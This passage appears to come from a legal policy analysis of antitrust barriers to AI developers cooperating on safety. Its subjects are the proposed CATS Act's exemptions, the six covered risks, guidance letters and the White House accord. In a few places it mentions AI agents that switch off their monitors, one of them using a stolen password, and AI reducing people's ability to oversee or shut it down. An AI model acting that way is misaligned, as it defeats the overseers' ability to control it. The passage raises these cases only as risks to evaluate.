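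He would rather have the agencies issue guidelines with an express safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least confirm that they would judge it under the rule of reason. They could also publish a short policy statement, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. He thinks official encouragement would help even without changing the law, because cautious companies would know that enforcers want them to cooperate. For pauses, he suggests amending the research act to allow temporary limits on output under a transparent process that officials could review.

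Others see less need for change. Miller argues that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel thought ordinary law could handle safety cooperation, though many also wanted guidance. One asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for letters, but also warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", as the steel companies did.

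Another panellist pointed out that if the agencies promised in guidance to accept a loss of competition whenever safety required it, they might contradict *Professional Engineers*, and companies could then ask for the same treatment for other social goals. The agencies can still explain which exchanges they think do little harm to competition, or improve products enough to justify some harm. Such guidance would help with jailbreaks and shared tests but not with a pause, whose main benefit is safety.

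The complaint about speed is weaker if developers prepare. The Justice Department cleared the electricity companies' whole programme in 2000, so they did not need a new letter for every warning about a cyberattack. AI developers could likewise ask the department to clear a standing arrangement with a list of permitted information, named contacts and a ban on discussing launches or prices. They might wait six months for the letter, but after that an engineer who found a jailbreak could warn the other developers the same day. The developers could also sign a research contract and register it, which would limit the damages they would owe if a subscriber sued over their joint work.

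A standing arrangement would not help a start-up that had not joined it, or an engineer who discovered a kind of danger the members had not foreseen. Its members would also need to agree on the rules before an emergency. But the Forum's members spent about a year negotiating their information-sharing agreement and could have asked for a letter during that time. Their lawyers may have judged the exchange safe enough without one, or thought a request would attract unwelcome attention.

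Advance preparation is much less useful for joint decisions about what to sell, which are the agreements developers are most afraid to make and the ones existing law protects least. The developers could ask the Justice Department to clear a plan to restrict access to their best models or delay a release, but it might refuse. Even if it agreed, subscribers could still sue for treble damages, and the research act would probably not apply.

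## The proposed antitrust exemption and its alternatives

Favourable letters and new guidelines would still leave developers open to lawsuits by subscribers, competitors and state attorneys general. Only Congress can give them a reliable defence. In July 2026, four of its members introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks (CATS) Act, which would do so for some safety work. The bill would protect agreements to delay a model as well as exchanges of information. Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December, and since September the companies and their critics have argued about whether AI developers should get any exemption.

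### The six covered risks

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would apply only to work on six risks:

1. **Foreign theft or misuse.** China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils, weaponises or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens US national security.
2. **Weapons.** AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
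3. **Critical infrastructure.** AI disrupts a system such as the power grid, or makes its operators lose control of it, and this is likely to have a significant effect on security or public health.
4. **Loss of control.** AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, restrict it or switch it off.
5. **Self-improvement.** AI improves itself or other AI autonomously and so creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above.
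6. **Unauthorised access.** An outsider could copy, distil or tamper with a model, either for one of the four countries or in a way that creates a substantial risk of another danger on the list.

Companies could act before an accident or attack happens, because the bill covers AI's potential to cause one at any stage from training to release.

### What the companies could do together

Under the exchange exemption, companies could give each other information or "assistance" relating to a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so it would cover most of the know-how that a patent licence leaves out. The companies would have to act in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with the risk, but the bill's definition of "exclusive" allows an insubstantial part of the work to serve other purposes.

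A company that receives help must use it only for such a purpose and must have reasonable internal controls against other uses. Suppose Google gives Anthropic some training data for a filter, and Anthropic uses the data to make its model better at biology. Anthropic would lose its protection, but Google would keep its own if it had acted in good faith.

The delay exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction. They would not have to wait for a reply, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

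The department would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Subscribers like those in *Buist v. Anthropic* might therefore never learn that an agreement had delayed the model they were waiting for. Some secrecy is justified, because a public notice that several new models can help make a virus would advertise the danger. But Congress could require the department to publish the length of each delay and the names of the companies once the danger had passed.

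To use either exemption in court, a company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and with the required exclusive purpose. Judges can seldom determine a company's purpose before both sides have exchanged documents, so many cases would probably continue past the first stage. A jury might reject the defence if one email showed an executive welcoming a two-month delay because the company's own model was late. The bill would therefore make developers less likely to lose a lawsuit, but they would still pay most of the cost of fighting one.

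The exchange exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 cybersecurity act has similar exclusions, but also excludes exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans. The sponsors probably left those two out of the exemption on purpose, because companies that want to stop distillation have to compare suspicious accounts, and companies that plan a delay have to discuss release dates. But that would leave only the purpose test and each company's internal controls to stop rivals from misusing launch plans.

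The list also does not apply to the delay exemption. A one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, omits this and presents the listed practices as simply illegal. Whether the list applies could matter for distillation. If the leading developers agreed to refuse every company that resells access to their models, a plaintiff could call the agreement a boycott. The developers could reply that they were limiting the use of AI, which the delay exemption allows if they notify the department first. They could not defend price-fixing this way, because a court would be unlikely to accept that its exclusive purpose was to reduce a security risk.

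The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemptions would not protect companies if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, an administration that opposed a six-month pause could argue that the pause would let a Chinese developer take the lead and use its models against the United States. This power gives the government a check on foolish agreements, but it also means that a pause could depend on who was in office.

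The bill takes its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 act, so its exemption would apply to compatible state laws as well as federal ones. It would not protect developers from European competition law or from claims by people their products injure.

### Three test cases

A filter against biological weapons fits the bill's terms well. If Google gave Anthropic a filter that stops a model from helping someone grow a dangerous virus, along with the training examples and two engineers for a month, the filter would address the weapons risk and everything Google provided would count as assistance. But if Google charged a royalty, a plaintiff could argue that it also wanted the money. The engineers would have to explain how to run the filter without discussing what it adds to the cost of each answer. If both companies promised not to release any model without the filter, they would have to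 notify the Justice Department, because they would be limiting releases.

**An evaluation for loss of control** should also qualify, since the permitted purposes include evaluating and testing. OpenAI could share a test that checks whether a coding agent will use a stolen password to switch off its monitor. The companies could probably also exchange scores for unreleased models, even though these are among their most sensitive information. They would need a safety reason, such as checking whether the test works on differently trained models, and would need to keep the scores from staff who plan launches. A test of whether an agent deletes files by mistake would probably not qualify, because an agent can make that mistake while its owner still has full control.

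A technique to protect minors appears to fall outside the bill. Suppose Meta and OpenAI cross-license patents on a method that recognises when a user is probably a child and stops the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. The bill lists six risks, but it mentions public health only in connection with critical infrastructure, and none of the other risks resembles this one. The two companies would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, under which a simple cross-licence would probably be lawful. But their lawyers might start to treat the six risks as the only subjects developers may discuss. Congress could prevent this by stating in the bill that cooperation is not unlawful merely because it falls outside the list.

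The minors example also shows a problem with general methods. A better way to train a model to refuse harmful requests would both protect children and stop people from making viruses. Much of its use would then be unrelated to the six risks, and a court might decide that the companies had not shared it for an exclusive security purpose. The bill therefore works best for specialised tools, although developers have most reason to fund general methods together.

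### How the bill developed

Representative Bob Latta first proposed the exemption in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covers nearly the same risks as the July bill, but the two versions differ in several ways that matter to companies:

| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about delays | Exchange information and assistance to coordinate their strategies | Coordinate and enter into agreements |
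| Who must receive notice of a delay | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| How the government can defeat the exemption | Either agency determines that the companies acted in bad faith or unreasonably harmed competition | The companies fail to prove their purpose, or the Attorney General shows in an injunction case that they are likely to increase the risks |
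| Distillation by a hostile country | Covered only as unauthorised access | Also covered as foreign theft or misuse |

The July version is better for developers. Under the June amendment, companies could have lost a protection they had already relied on if an official decided that they had unreasonably harmed competition.

Latta introduced the bill on 23 July with Representative George Whitesides and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) names seven more supporters in the House and says companies could coordinate through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. It also lists 14 organisations that endorsed the bill. Google is the only leading AI developer among them. The others include groups worried about catastrophic risks, such as the Future of Life Institute, and groups more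 concerned with competition from China, such as the America First Policy Institute.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) calls the exemption a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor". It quotes Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, who accepted that sharing between rivals can harm competition but thought the bill was "well crafted to minimize this concern". Both releases focus on Chinese espionage, and neither explains that American companies could use the delay exemption to stop training larger models because of a danger unrelated to China.

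In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, before negotiations. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that they later lost it. As of early December, the exemption does not appear to have become law in any form. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

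### The dispute after Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei's September call to pace AI development, which included a request for a narrow waiver, brought a little-noticed bill into public debate. The companies argue that no leading developer can slow down alone without falling behind, and that antitrust law makes it legally risky to slow down together. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could either add safe harbours for safety work to existing laws or, as the CATS Act does, copy the cybersecurity exemption.

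Just Security gives a more specific example, based on a recent executive order that asks developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Officials had reportedly considered 90 days. Several companies might be willing to offer 90 but fear that a rival would use the extra 60 to take their customers. If they all agreed to wait, a plaintiff could accuse them of restricting output. This is a good argument for the delay exemption, because the extra time would go to officials, who have no product to sell. But the government could solve the same problem by requiring every developer to allow a 90-day review.

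Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking an exemption so they can agree to limit development. The two requests are compatible if the exemption is a stopgap until Congress regulates. However, the CATS Act has no expiry date, so it would protect joint delays even after Congress had set its own conditions for releasing a model. Ending the delay exemption at that point would answer much of Ferguson's objection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argued that companies free of legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If they still shared nothing, the public would know that antitrust law had not been the main obstacle.

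Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. According to the article, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. The exemption sounds much broader than the waiver Amodei requested in public.

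The charge does not fit a purely voluntary pause, because a company that refused to join could use the time to catch up. It fits better if the leaders also hold everyone else back, for example by persuading cloud companies not to host models from developers that had not paused. Congress could reduce this danger by also applying the ban on boycotts to the delay exemption, with an exception for dealing with suspected copiers. The administration does not seem to oppose all cooperation. According to Just Security, it promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

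According to Law360, the EU's competition chief argued in September that competition between AI developers reduces risk. The carmakers' smog agreement supports that view, since a company that competes on safety can show that a safeguard works and embarrass the others into using it. Competition does less to prevent harm to people who aren't the developer's customers. A bank may stop using a developer whose agents switch off the systems monitoring them, but it has little reason to do so because the developer's chatbot might help a criminal poison someone else.

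Her view would matter to American developers even if Congress passed the bill, because the European Commission could still fine them for a delay they had properly notified in Washington. The developers could limit an agreed delay to the American market, but not a pause in training, because they sell the same models in Europe.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. That charge is hard to reconcile with how the Forum's members handled distillation, since they avoided discussing countermeasures that would have made all of them money. The large developers also disagree about whether they need an exemption, since OpenAI is willing to go ahead without one. That willingness supports the view that companies can hold useful safety talks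 under existing law, but it does not show that they could lawfully agree to a pause.

Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel in November opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One worried that new technology would make a statute obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change or withdraw guidance. Developers could reply that they can't rely on guidance that is so easy to change or withdraw. Putting an expiry date in the statute would be a better way to keep it from becoming obsolete, if Congress renewed it more promptly than it has renewed the 2015 act. Another panellist preferred a business review letter to an exemption but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

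One panellist objected that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentives to protect the public. On this view, an exemption gives companies more freedom when the government should be telling them what to do.

### A legal duty in place of an agreement

If a law requires every developer to test its models and fix serious faults before release, the developers do not need an agreement with each other to do so. As Felstead points out, companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The law also binds companies that would never have joined a voluntary scheme, so no company can gain by staying out.

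A legal duty is a good substitute for promises about conduct, such as a minimum safety score or a pause, but it does not give developers the techniques they need to comply. A small developer required to stop 99% of dangerous requests still needs a filter that can do it, though the duty may make the developer more willing to pay for one.

Liability could have the same effect. In the example at the start, sharing a safeguard would have cost its owner $50 million and saved it only $20 million, so the owner would need at least $30 million to share it. If the rival had to pay the full $20 billion cost of an accident, cutting its risk by one percentage point would save it $200 million in expected damages, and the two companies could easily agree on a price. An ordinary licence of this kind raises few antitrust problems. But the incentive would be weaker if the rival could not afford $20 billion,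 or if victims could not prove that its model had caused the harm.

Members of Congress have proposed several duties of this sort:

- **Risk management.** Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.
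- **Shutdown orders.** Under a bipartisan bill in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down an AI system capable of catastrophic harm.
- **Liability.** Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat drafted legislation in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks the same day.

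None of these proposals appears close to becoming law. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November election. Congress might therefore take longer to impose a duty than to pass the narrower CATS Act.

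States can impose duties on developers without waiting for Congress, as California and New York have done, but they have less power to authorise private agreements. Since 1980 the Supreme Court has protected such agreements from federal antitrust law only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises the companies. California could order developers to delay a dangerous model, but it could not simply let them decide among themselves when to do so.

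The government can also bring companies together without ordering them to do anything. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal for federal guidance on distillation and a government-led industry effort on cyber defence. Companies would face little antitrust risk if each decided alone whether to follow the guidance, but a joint decision to refuse the same customers would still be an agreement, even if they made it at a government meeting.

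### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised to introduce robust internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and have a committee of its board review the results. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

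The accord does little to replace the agreements that developers say they need. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on controls, audits and board oversight, but not on sharing techniques or incident data. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves", which is almost the opposite of a slowdown. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but probably no legal penalty. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

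The reported terms include no antitrust protection, and the president's signature does not provide any. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise its price argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their programme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not obtained official approval in the way Congress had set out. AI developers that agreed to delay a model could not defend themselves by saying the White House had approved.

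The companies need little protection for what they promised. Each can hire an auditor and set up a board committee without jointly deciding prices, products or release dates. The next steps may need more care, because auditors may want common standards for judging whether a company's controls are robust. If officials write those standards, the antitrust risk is small. If the companies write them together, they should avoid limiting how safe anyone may be or setting a requirement that only large developers can afford to meet. An auditor hired by several of the companies must not pass one company's plans to another.

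The White House could protect a future accord under an existing law, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this procedure during the pandemic for an agreement on distributing medical supplies. Before approval, the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose. A joint response to foreign distillation might meet that test, but a general slowdown would be much harder to justify under a law about national defence, especially under an administration that wants AI development to go faster.
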